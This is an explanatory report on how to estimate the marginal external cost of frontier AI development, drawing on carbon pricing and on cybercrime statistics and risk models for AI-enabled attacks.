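# Estimating the marginal external cost of frontier AI development

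## What a marginal external cost is, and how carbon is priced

The marginal external cost of frontier AI development is the harm to outsiders from one more unit of it, such as training one more model or putting one more on sale. Frontier developers are the companies training models at or near the highest capability then available, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For climate change, governments have used a similar figure called the social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of the worldwide damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. No accepted figure exists for AI. Estimating one would require knowing what damage AI does now, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, what the catastrophe would cost, and how much any single developer changes that likelihood. Only the current damage can be measured, and only in part. The rest depend on expert judgement or assumption.

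### Marginal, average and total

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on third parties without compensation and that market prices do not reflect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of ways governments might tax the industry, uses roughly this definition. A firm that buys access to a coding model and loses a day to its mistakes bears a private cost, which it can weigh before renewing the contract. If a hospital loses its records to an attacker using the same model, that cost is external, because the hospital was never party to any contract and the model's price does not reflect its loss. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920, using factory smoke as an example, though he did not use the word "externality". Spillovers can also be benefits, as when one firm's discovery helps its rivals.

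A hypothetical example shows why economists insist on the word "marginal". A plant dumps truckloads of waste into a lake, harming a fishery there. Each load saves the plant less than the one before and does more harm, because the fish are already weakened.

| Loads dumped | Total damage | Average damage per load | Damage added by the last load | Plant's saving on the last load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
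| 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $400 | $200 | $300 | $900 |
| 3 | $900 | $300 | $500 | $800 |
| 4 | $1,600 | $400 | $700 | $600 |

The total external cost of four loads is $1,600, an average of $400 a load. The marginal external cost of the fourth load is the $700 it adds to the total. With no tax, the plant dumps all four loads, although the fourth saves it only $600 and costs the fishery $700. Charging the average, $400 a load, doesn't change this, because the $600 the plant saves by dumping the fourth load is still more than the charge. At $700 a load, the plant stops at three, which is the right number because each of the first three loads saves the plant more than it costs the fishery.

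A tax set equal to the marginal external cost is a Pigouvian tax. Its purpose is to lead the plant in the example to the right decision about its last load. The tax is a poor measure of what the plant owes the fishery, since the plant pays $2,100 on three loads that did $900 of damage. If the plant passes some of the tax on to its customers, Faivre and Cen point out that this can serve the same purpose, because higher prices reduce demand for the harmful activity. If the government sets the rate too low, part of the harm stays unpriced.

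The marginal external cost can also be lower than the average. If the fourth load kills the last of the fish, a fifth does no further damage, so its marginal external cost is zero while the average is still $320. Similarly, dividing the total risk from AI by the number of models trained gives an average, which could be far above or far below the risk that one more model adds.

### From one tonne to a price

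Carbon dioxide is the externality whose cost governments have estimated most elaborately. The fullest official US estimate is in the Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). EPA began with projections of population, income and emissions to the year 2300. It fed the emissions into a simplified climate model, which converts emissions into concentrations of gas in the atmosphere, and concentrations into warming. It then converted warming into money using damage functions, which are equations relating temperature and sea level to losses such as reduced harvests, ill health and flooded property. Each loss is valued at what the people affected would pay to avoid it. EPA averaged the results from three sets of damage functions, one for regions within countries, one for whole countries and one fitted to the results of earlier studies.

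All this yields a forecast of total damage, which is not yet a price. To get the marginal figure the analysts ran the whole chain a second time, with an extra pulse of carbon dioxide in one year and everything else unchanged. The difference between the two runs, divided by the size of the pulse, is the harm one tonne does in each later year. The last step is discounting, which marks down future damage against present damage at a yearly rate. With a constant rate *r*, the calculation is

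social cost of carbon = Σ (damage with the extra tonne in year *t* − damage without it in year *t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *t* counts years from the emission and the sum runs over all of them. The rate matters a great deal, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long. At 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today; at 2% it counts as about $14.

EPA's own discount rates start at a chosen level and decline over time, following a formula from the mathematician Frank Ramsey that links discounting to economic growth. Some critics reject that framework outright. *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics*, a short essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that economists have begun applying Ramsey's model to AI even though its scientific basis is weak.

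Two sets of official values have dominated American policy. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases' *Technical Support Document* (2021) gave $51 for a tonne emitted in 2020, at a discount rate of 3%. The same models gave $14 at 5% and $76 at 2.5%. The group added a fourth value, $152, from the 95th percentile of the results at 3%, to show agencies what a bad but unlikely outcome might cost. EPA's 2023 figure for the same year was $190 at a starting rate of 2%, with $120 at 2.5% and $340 at 1.5%. Both sets are in 2020 dollars. Much of the increase from $51 to $190 comes from the lower discount rate, but EPA's figure is higher even at 2.5% ($120 compared with $76) because it uses revised climate and damage models and discount rates that fall over time.

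EPA acknowledged that even the higher number omits most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather, and the crossing of tipping points, and that omitted damages are counted as zero. The carbon price therefore mainly reflects gradual harm. With AI, abrupt and extreme outcomes are the chief worry, so an estimate that omitted them would miss most of what people want to know.

### What the US government does with the figure in 2026

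Federal agencies began using these values regularly in 2008, after an appeals court sent back a fuel-economy rule because the Department of Transportation had put no value on cutting emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied but held that the value was "certainly not zero". Later administrations raised and lowered the values. Between 2017 and 2020, EPA tried to count only damage inside the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%, two choices that lower the estimate.

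As of 2026 the federal government has largely stopped using any estimate of the cost of emissions. An executive order of January 2025 disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its documents. Jeffrey Bossert Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, followed with instructions to agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). Clark wrote that there was no longer a uniform federal estimate and that the occasions for putting a money value on emissions would be "few to none". Even where courts require agencies to count the tonnes, Clark told them not to convert the tonnes into dollars. Clark's reasons were mostly about uncertainty over how emissions lead to economic damage, how fast every country will grow, what technology will do, and which discount rate to use. Clark argued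 that setting such doubtful figures beside firmer compliance costs misleads the public.

Most of those doubts apply with more force to AI. The usual answer is that leaving a cost out of a sum has the same effect as setting it at zero. EPA's 2026 repeal of greenhouse gas standards for motor vehicles shows that the value chosen for carbon can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026), EPA expected the repeal to add 8,300 million tonnes of emissions by 2055, put no money value on the resulting climate harm, and estimated the repeal's net effect at between a cost of $180 billion and a benefit of $920 billion. At a flat $51 a tonne, the added emissions would cost about $420 billion, and the most favourable scenario would still show a net benefit. At $190, they would cost about $1.6 trillion, and every scenario would show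 a net cost. This arithmetic is rough, since the official values rise with the year of emission and future tonnes need discounting.

EPA took the same approach to power plants. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, noted that the agency's proposal to repeal limits on their greenhouse gas emissions put no monetary value on the added emissions. EPA made the repeal final in September 2026 (Law360, *EPA Repeals Power Plant Greenhouse Gas Rule*). In a filing from the California Attorney General's Office, a group of states objected that giving emission cuts no value is arbitrary and said that they weigh these costs in their own decisions. Governments outside Washington still recognize the social cost of carbon. Canada adopted values identical to EPA's in 2023, and the new energy plan of Virginia's governor refers to the concept (Pope, 2026, *What exactly is the "social cost"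 of carbon emissions?*).

### Why a tonne is a convenient unit

Although its value is disputed, carbon has three features that make a single price possible. First, a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. EPA notes that a tonne released abroad harms Americans as much as one released at home. Second, inspectors can measure emissions or calculate them from the fuel a plant burns. Third, each source is a small share of the total. Based on Congressional Research Service figures, the whole American motor fleet produced about 4% of world greenhouse gas emissions in 2005, and a single car or power station produces a tiny fraction of that.

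If one source barely changes the world's climate, each tonne it emits does nearly the same damage, so an analyst can calculate the harm by multiplying tonnes by the price per tonne. If a source were large enough to change the climate by itself, the price per tonne would change as it emitted more, as with the plant on the lake.

A marginal price charges each source for its share of the harm, however small. When EPA repealed the vehicle standards, it argued that they were futile because they had no material effect on the climate problem. That is a bad argument, because it would excuse nearly any single source.

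Carbon is priced by the tonne, but AI development has no obvious equivalent unit. One candidate is the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Another is the unit of compute, a fixed amount of the computation used to train or run models, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The third is the deployment, the decision to make a model available, whether only inside the company, to vetted customers, to the paying public or as downloadable weights. Risk may not track any of these as closely as warming tracks carbon dioxide emissions.

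Where to place the charge depends partly on where the harm arises. Faivre and Cen suggest charging close to the final user when harm grows with use and users can switch to something less harmful, as with electricity. They favour a charge nearer the source when the harm is hard to reverse and begins with production, and give the example of powerful models being available without restrictions or safeguards. This suggests a charge at training or release for the most serious risks, and an ongoing charge on use for everyday risks.

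### The sum for AI

Faivre and Cen also provide a table of harms that might qualify as AI externalities, including data centres' electricity and water use, lost jobs, pollution, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophe. They do not count every harm as an externality. For example, they exclude the replacement of workers by machines in itself, but its wider effects on public budgets and on the value of people's skills may qualify. Most of the listed harms are hard to trace to AI. A utility can meter a data centre, but it is hard to separate the centre's AI work from its other computing, or to link a lost job or a false belief to a particular system.

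The last two entries differ from the others because the harm lies wholly or partly in the future. Faivre and Cen write that the expected harm from cyber misuse is uncertain until someone misuses the model, and that it is hard to forecast who the attackers will be or which capabilities they will exploit. They count the victims' direct losses, legal burdens, and later spending on insurance and stronger defences as part of this harm. They define catastrophic risk as loss of control over AI systems or misuse on the scale of an engineered plague, and call the capabilities involved, the probability and the expected harm all inherently speculative. They add that the possibility of disaster imposes costs even if disaster never comes, through fear and what society spends in response. Catastrophic risk is an externality because developers collect the gains from building more capable systems, while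 everyone, including people not yet born, bears the risk.

A price for AI has to put the measurable harms and the speculative ones into one sum:

**marginal external cost = added present-day harm + (added probability of catastrophe × loss) − costs the developer already bears − benefits to outsiders**

Each term refers to one more unit of the activity, compared with what would have happened if the developer had not trained or released the model (the counterfactual).

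- Added present-day harm is the extra damage of kinds already occurring, such as fraud or cyberattacks, that the unit causes.
- Added probability of catastrophe is the amount by which the unit raises the chance of a disaster.
- Loss is the money value of what the disaster would destroy, chiefly human lives.
- Costs the developer already bears are the parts of the harm that it pays for itself, for example through court awards, and that are therefore no longer external.
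- Benefits to outsiders are gains to people who neither built the model nor paid for it, such as patients helped by a discovery that the model made possible.

The carbon method helps least with the product in brackets. Suppose, for illustration, that one more unit adds one chance in a billion of a catastrophe costing $1,000 trillion. The expected loss is then $1 million. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 billion, and nobody can run the world with and without the extra model to find out which figure is closer to the truth. The subtractions can matter as much. EPA's carbon figure also subtracts the gains from warming from the losses, and for some AI models the benefits to outsiders might outweigh everything else. The marginal external cost would then be negative, and Pigou's reasoning would imply a subsidy.

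## Measuring the damage AI misuse does today

Added present-day harm is the only term in that sum supported by records, and the best records concern fraud and hacking. Analysts measure these crimes by adding up the complaints victims file, by surveying a sample of people or firms and scaling up the answers, or by tracking the number of incidents over time and looking for a jump. Complaint records leave out everyone who never complains. Surveys reach some of those people, but a few enormous losses can dominate the average, so the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include one. A time series shows when something changed but not why. All three methods are also limited because victims seldom know what software the criminal used.

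### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion, and began to mark those related to AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

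IC3 files each complaint under one type of crime, such as investment fraud or extortion, and adds the tag "AI Related" if the complaint refers to AI. The definition does not require that the criminal used AI or that the crime depended on it. For example, a complaint about a bogus "AI trading" scheme would fit the definition if the victim mentioned the sales pitch, even if the fraudster had written every message without AI.

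Investment scams account for most of the losses, at $632 million. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, accounts for another $30 million. Hacking hardly appears in the tagged complaints, with only 16 concerning ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and no losses recorded for those 16. The tables by type of crime cover only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million in losses, leaving nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million unassigned.

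The $893 million figure is probably too low. A well-made voice clone or chatbot script works because the victim does not notice it, so the victim won't report that AI was involved. Many victims of online crime never contact the FBI; according to a former head of IC3, only 10% to 12% of American victims filed complaints in 2016. IC3's ransomware losses also exclude lost business, staff time and repairs, and some companies report an attack without estimating their losses.

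Other factors inflate the figure. Victims usually report a loss soon after it happens, and some later recover money from a bank, an insurer or the police. The tag also includes crimes in which AI played a trivial part. The FBI notes that total investment losses exceeded $8 billion and takes this as a sign that many victims did not realize AI was involved. That inference is weak, because the gap between total and AI-tagged investment losses would also exist if most of those scams had used no AI. IC3 did not track AI before 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare with.

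### A baseline for all cybercrime

A different approach is to start from the total cost of cybercrime and estimate how much AI would have to raise it to matter. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organization GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates ranging from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. The largest, $22.5 trillion, came from a 2018 RAND Corporation model and would equal about 22% of world output. That model took the proportional losses of firms hit badly enough to appear in an incident database and applied them to every firm in the same sector.

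Their own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has three components.

The first is about $200 billion in losses and clean-up costs for businesses and public bodies. It rests on a British government survey of 2,180 businesses, in which 43% had suffered a breach or attack in the past year and 16% of those had suffered some real harm from it. The harmed firms' worst incident cost them £8,260 on average. Multiplying these figures and converting to dollars gives about $726 for every British business, harmed or not. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for incidents other than the worst one. They then multiplied it by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by about 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is about $175 billion, which they round up to $200 billion.

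The tripling is an acknowledged guess. The survey implies about 20 attacks a year for each affected business. The same arithmetic gives less than $60 billion if only each business's worst attack did any damage, and almost $1.2 trillion if all 20 were equally bad. The survey has cost data from fewer than 80 large businesses, so including or missing one giant employer could change its average a lot.

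Individuals lose about another $200 billion. This estimate starts from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, which covered six kinds of crime and found an average loss of $49 per adult per year, counting those who lost nothing. GovAI's calculation raises this by a quarter for inflation and divides it by 30%, on the assumption that the six crimes make up that share of all cybercrime against individuals. It then multiplies by 267 million American adults and by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the American one. Lukosiute and colleagues also give a figure of 14% for 2024, after years of growth in cryptocurrency and investment fraud that the survey did not cover. Using 14% instead of 30% would more than double the result, to about $440 billion.

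The remaining $100 billion is spending on defence. Market researchers estimate that the world spent between $155 billion and $244 billion on cybersecurity in 2024. Lukosiute and colleagues took $200 billion and counted only the half they assumed paid for prevention, because the business component already includes the cost of responding to attacks.

As a check, they scaled IC3's 2024 total up to the whole world. Direct losses come to about $630 billion if victims report one loss in ten, and about $70 billion if they report nine in ten. The survey-based figure falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that many other figures would too.

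Given a baseline for damage, we can easily calculate how large an AI effect would have to be to add a given amount. Two amounts of interest are the thresholds for catastrophic harm in OpenAI's safety framework, which uses hundreds of billions of dollars, and in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, which uses $1 billion.

| Damage added by AI per year | Rise needed if the baseline is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
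|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

Criminals doing familiar things somewhat faster could raise the damage by 20%, but the totals wouldn't reveal the increase because the interval around the baseline spans a factor of ten. Lukosiute and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They suggest watching for narrower signs, such as AI-written code in malicious software or fraud gangs hiring fewer people, and having a standing panel of experts assess the combined evidence.

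### From losses to external costs

The FBI's figure of $893 million covers crimes in which someone mentioned AI, and GovAI's figure of $500 billion covers all cybercrime, most of which is not due to AI. Neither is an external cost of AI, because neither subtracts the baseline harm, meaning the harm that would have occurred without AI.

Suppose a fraudster who used to take $1,000 a month from each of two victims starts using a chatbot and now takes $1,000 a month from each of three. The full $3,000 involves AI, but AI caused only $1,000 of the loss. If the chatbot only saves the fraudster time and the number of victims stays at two, AI caused none of the loss. Complaint records can't distinguish these cases because each victim reports one crime and doesn't know about the others. Models of uplift, the increase in harm that AI causes over the baseline, are meant to estimate the difference in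 advance.

The size of the damage also depends on what counts as a loss. When a scammer takes $1,000 from a pensioner, the scammer gains what the pensioner loses, so an economist adding up society's wealth would call the $1,000 a transfer. The economist would instead count as losses the scammer's working hours, the fees for laundering the money, the bank's investigation, and the pensioner's distress. In GovAI's estimate, roughly $275 billion of the $500 billion is money taken from victims, and the other $225 billion is resources spent on repair and prevention.

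For a Pigouvian tax, though, the stolen $1,000 still counts in full. If the scammer paid for the AI, the pensioner was not a party to that sale, so the whole loss is external. It would also take a charge of $1,000 to make the theft pointless. An estimate of marginal external cost should therefore include stolen money, while an estimate of how much poorer AI crime makes the world should leave most of it out. The two estimates can differ by half or more, and a price on AI should be based on marginal external cost.

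The real costs of a scam can be worse than the transfer of money. The FBI reports that criminal organizations in Southeast Asia run many of the largest cryptocurrency scams using trafficked people as forced labour. GovAI's total excludes the forced labourers' suffering, the distress of scam victims, and the wider loss of trust in doing business online.

When a hospital buys better monitoring because attacks have become cheaper, that spending is a cost even if no attacker ever reaches the hospital. Only the increase in defence spending caused by AI belongs in AI's external cost. If organizations spend enough to keep losses flat, a chart of losses will show no effect of AI even though defence spending has risen. Defenders use AI too, and whatever it saves outsiders has to be subtracted from the total.

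### Did AI cause the rise in attacks in autumn 2026?

A sudden jump in a data series can reveal damage that annual totals hide. In the autumn of 2026, several series jumped at once, and officials and journalists blamed AI.

The most direct evidence comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, which in late November reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency covered the subject in its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, and *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) described how the attacks work: criminals take software that security professionals built to test their own defences and run it with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Organizations in several sectors had reported such incidents. This evidence comes from attacks in which somebody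 identified the tools, so it links AI to particular incidents, which a national total cannot do.

"A marked rise" is less helpful for estimating how many attacks AI caused, because it doesn't give the size of the increase. The NCSC added that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. If so, AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and some of them would have happened without it, but later or more slowly.

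Three weeks earlier the agency had sounded more cautious. According to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), British officials pointed to a surge in software flaws companies were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. The two statements are compatible because attackers can do more with old flaws without using the new ones.

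Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission received 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September and 1,256 for the previous fiscal year. The average rose from about 10 reports a day in September to about 52 in October. The count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so the full number is probably higher.

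One attack can lead to many reports, though. Companies must notify the commission within three to five days of discovering a breach, and *Double Trouble* (2026), an analysis by the staff of Nippon.com, points out that one attack on a cloud provider can affect many companies at once. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes an intrusion on 13 November that led to breaches at about 2,200 companies. The target was Plaid, whose service many businesses use to distribute information. If each of the affected companies filed a report, the reports from that one intrusion would exceed the October figure.

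Double counting explains only part of the increase. A private survey cited by Jiji Press found fewer than 10 breaches a month at the providers themselves until the summer, and 52 in November. So attacks on shared services rose at least fivefold, and the way companies report them made the increase look larger.

It is harder to say whether AI caused the jump. *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of criminals using AI tools. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* suggests that AI contributed by letting foreign hackers work in Japanese. But good machine translation had been available for years by October 2026, so it explains a gradual rise better than a fivefold jump in a month. A rival explanation is that Japanese security is poor, which the hacking group Qilin claims in News On Japan's *Japan's Cybersecurity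 Vulnerabilities Exposed as AI-Powered Attacks Rise*. Poor security also doesn't explain a sudden jump well, unless something else changed at the same time. That change might have been the arrival of cheap AI agents, a single new criminal campaign, or a run of publicized breaches that led other companies to check their own systems.

If AI had removed a language barrier, attacks in Japan should have risen faster than in English-speaking countries over the same months. Consistent counts from several countries would show whether they did. Investigators could also record, for a random sample of incidents, whether the attacker used AI agents and how long each step took. Judging mainly by the British reports, AI probably increased the number of attacks in autumn 2026, but none of these series measures the size of the increase. They also do not measure the cost of the attacks, since a stolen customer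 list may lead to a large fraud or to no loss.

### A low and a high figure

The data do allow a rough range for the yearly loss that AI causes, provided the guesses stay visible. The calculation is

**AI-caused loss = losses to victims × share involving AI × share of those losses that would not have happened without AI**

The low case uses the FBI's 2025 figures unadjusted, which assumes that every victim complained and that every victim of AI noticed its use. It multiplies American losses by GovAI's factor of 3.8 to estimate worldwide losses, and assumes that a tenth of the losses involving AI would not have happened without it. The high case uses GovAI's figure of $400 billion for losses and clean-up costs, excluding defence. It assumes that victims notice AI only a fifth of the time and that none of the losses involving AI would have happened without it.

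| | Low | High | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide losses to victims | $79 billion | $400 billion | Complaints scaled up; surveys scaled up |
| Share involving AI | 4.3% | 21.4% | FBI tag; FBI tag times an assumed five |
| Share of those losses AI caused | 10% | 100% | Assumed |
| AI-caused loss per year | $0.34 billion | $86 billion | |
| Loss per AI user per year | $0.34 | $86 | Divided by one billion users |

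The high figure is about 250 times the low one. Disagreement over the size of cybercrime accounts for a factor of five, and the chance that victims don't notice AI was used accounts for another five. The remaining factor of ten comes from uncertainty about how much of the loss AI caused, and it is the only one with no data behind it. The true figure could also fall outside this range, because AI might have caused less than a tenth of the losses in which it appears, and the true total of cybercrime might be twice GovAI's central figure. If AI led organizations to spend just 1% more on prevention, that would add $1 billion a year, three times the low figure for losses.

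The last row divides by one billion users, a round number on the low side for late 2026. The resulting average external cost is a poor guide to the marginal one, because one more criminal gang might add millions of dollars in fraud, while one more person using a chatbot for homework adds almost nothing. A charge of $86 on every account would fall almost entirely on people who haven't defrauded anyone. The attackers the NCSC describes, who run open models or buy access from illegal resellers, would mostly avoid it.

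## Modelling the extra harm from releasing a particular model

To estimate uplift in advance, researchers ask what attackers could do with a given AI model and what that would cost their victims. They apply one formula to each kind of attack:

**expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success**

The analyst works this out with and without the AI model, then adds up the differences across all kinds of attack. For business email compromise, for example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) assumes that without AI criminals make 2 million attempts a year, 17% of them succeed, and each success costs $250,000, for a total of $85 billion. It assumes that a very capable AI model would lead to 300,000 more attempts, 20% of which would succeed, adding $15 billion.

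The last step adjusts for the release condition, because the harm depends on who can get hold of the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the extra harm by a number that equals 1 for public paid access. It is far below 1 when only vetted customers have access, since few criminals would pass the vetting. It is above 1 for downloadable weights, since anyone can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

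### From test scores to attacks

A developer can test whether its model solves hacking puzzles, but not how many more gangs will start using ransomware once the model is on sale. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to link such test results to real-world attacks for SaferAI, a research organization. They built nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments spying on each other. Each scenario splits the number of attempted attacks into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks. The starting values came from crime data and case studies, mostly from before criminals made much use of AI.

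Murray and colleagues used two existing sets of test tasks to link the formula to AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Experts were asked to estimate each factor in the formula, assuming that an AI model could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

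Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, giving two rounds of answers with a discussion between rounds. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine judged only ransomware attacks on small firms. For the full set of scenarios, the team simulated experts by instructing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

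With the best AI of October 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose much further with an AI able to solve every task in both sets. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it made attacks more successful or more damaging.

The two exceptions were espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large firms, where expected harm fell. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause: the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by cutting off the long upper tail. These falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful.

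In the ransomware scenario for small firms, estimates from simulated experts can be compared with those from human experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If one estimator's figures for the number of attackers, the attacks per attacker and the damage per attack are each 70% below another's, the product is 37 times lower. In the study, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

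Eight of the nine results rest only on simulated experts, whose estimates were low in the one case that could be checked. In the human estimates, a few very high answers pulled the average above the middle half of the range of answers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The tests also became outdated quickly. The best model solved roughly 55% to 60% of Cybench when Murray and colleagues ran their study. By July 2026 the best models were solving about 93%, so Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark from their own work.

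### A figure for Claude Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first gave the model only to about 150 vetted organizations that defend software. The calculation estimates what a wider release would have cost.

Anterola and colleagues start from the $500 billion baseline for all cybercrime and divide it among ten kinds of attack, by attackers at five levels of skill. For each kind, they choose how many attempts AI would add, from 2% to 20% of the existing number, and how often those would succeed. They describe nearly all these inputs as their own assumptions, made to illustrate the method. The main exception is the 60% success rate for attacks on large companies, which comes from a test by the UK government's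 AI Security Institute. In that test, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 tries. No model released before 2026 had completed it.

The total for public access is $67.9 billion a year. Other release conditions give very different results.

| Release condition | Harm relative to public access | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
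| Public paid access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 58% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.5% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0% | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues also estimate that, to keep the extra harm under $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of the exposure under public access. They take the $1 billion benchmark from California's SB 53. The implied harm of public release is $1 billion ÷ 0.015, or about $67 billion, which matches the total in their tables apart from rounding. The ten rows behind that total also add up correctly. These checks confirm the arithmetic but do not validate the inputs, and the 1.5% depends on those inputs. The limit would be about 7% with a baseline of $100 billion and about 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion.

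The percentages in the table affect the result more than any other input, and nobody has measured them. In principle, each one combines how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, how often the developer fails to notice them, and how likely the model is to leak. A developer could measure some of these factors, for example by hiring people to try to pass its identity checks under false names. If vetting let through three times as much misuse as Anterola and colleagues assume, harm from vetted access would reach about $1 billion.

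Anthropic later released Claude Fable, the version of Mythos with strong safeguards against hacking, to the public. It belongs somewhere between the rows for safety filters and vetted customers, whose values differ by a factor of more than 120.

### The models already on sale

The $67.9 billion is the difference in annual harm between a world with a Mythos-level model and a world with no AI. A developer deciding on a release needs a different baseline, the harm from older models that criminals can already use. For a model that never completes the simulated attack, Anterola and colleagues' method still gives $49.9 billion a year, almost all of it from phishing, common malware and fraud. Public release of a Mythos-level model would therefore add $18 billion a year to the harm from older models. Compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 tries, it would add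 $12 billion.

The relevant figure for a marginal external cost is $18 billion or $12 billion. The $49.9 billion is an estimate of the harm that AI models could already cause by early 2026. It falls in the upper part of the $0.34 billion to $86 billion range worked out above from crime records.

Both the total and the addition depend on choices that could reasonably have been different. The rows below on defenders and on the baseline use variations that Anterola and colleagues tried. The other two rows come from rerunning their formula with one assumption changed.

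| Assumption | Total from public access | Added beyond older models |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $67.9 billion | $18 billion |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | $36 billion |
| Defenders' AI prevents half the harm from less skilled attackers | $43.1 billion | $18 billion |
| 8.4% of added attacks on large companies succeed, instead of 60% | $52.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
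| Existing attempts also succeed more often | $164 billion | $48 billion |

The 8.4% comes from the same paper, in which Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate against large companies stage by stage, borrowing most of the numbers from the SaferAI study. It is about one-seventh of the 60% measured in the tests, and they do not resolve the discrepancy. The 60% is also uncertain because ten attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and because success in a fixed simulation does not establish that a model would succeed against a real company. However, models complete more of the simulated attack when given more computing time, and the testers found no point at which extra time stopped helping.

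The published total from Anterola and colleagues counts the attempts that AI adds, but not any improvement in the attempts criminals would have made anyway. The last row includes that improvement, because a tool that helps newcomers succeed more often should help experienced criminals too. Giving their existing attempts the same success rates adds about $97 billion.

### Worms and blackouts

The two most skilled levels of attacker account for less than 1% of the $67.9 billion, although a single success at those levels could cost from $50 million to $10 billion. Two GovAI reports on large-loss scenarios give some idea of whether that share is too small.

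Halstead and Righetti studied worms, malicious programs that spread between computers on their own, that lock or destroy data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. The expected loss from major worms averaged on the order of $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025. The worst plausible worm today might cost around $150 billion.

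They argue that few people launch such attacks because it is very hard to write "elite exploits", tools that take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. They consider a freely downloadable AI model, without safeguards, that would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write one in three months. They combine estimates of how many attackers would be able and willing to act with a range of damages, and estimate that such a model would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year. Under the assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, downloadable weights would add only about $0.5 billion through the two most skilled levels of attacker, so worms alone could cost two to twenty times as much as that part of their total.

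Halstead and Righetti also surveyed about 20 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events). The typical expert thought the new capability would raise yearly worm damage from $15 billion to $67 billion, and the typical superforecaster from $10 billion to $33 billion. These increases are far above the risk model's $1 billion to $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti distrust the survey estimates because the starting figures are about ten times the historical average.

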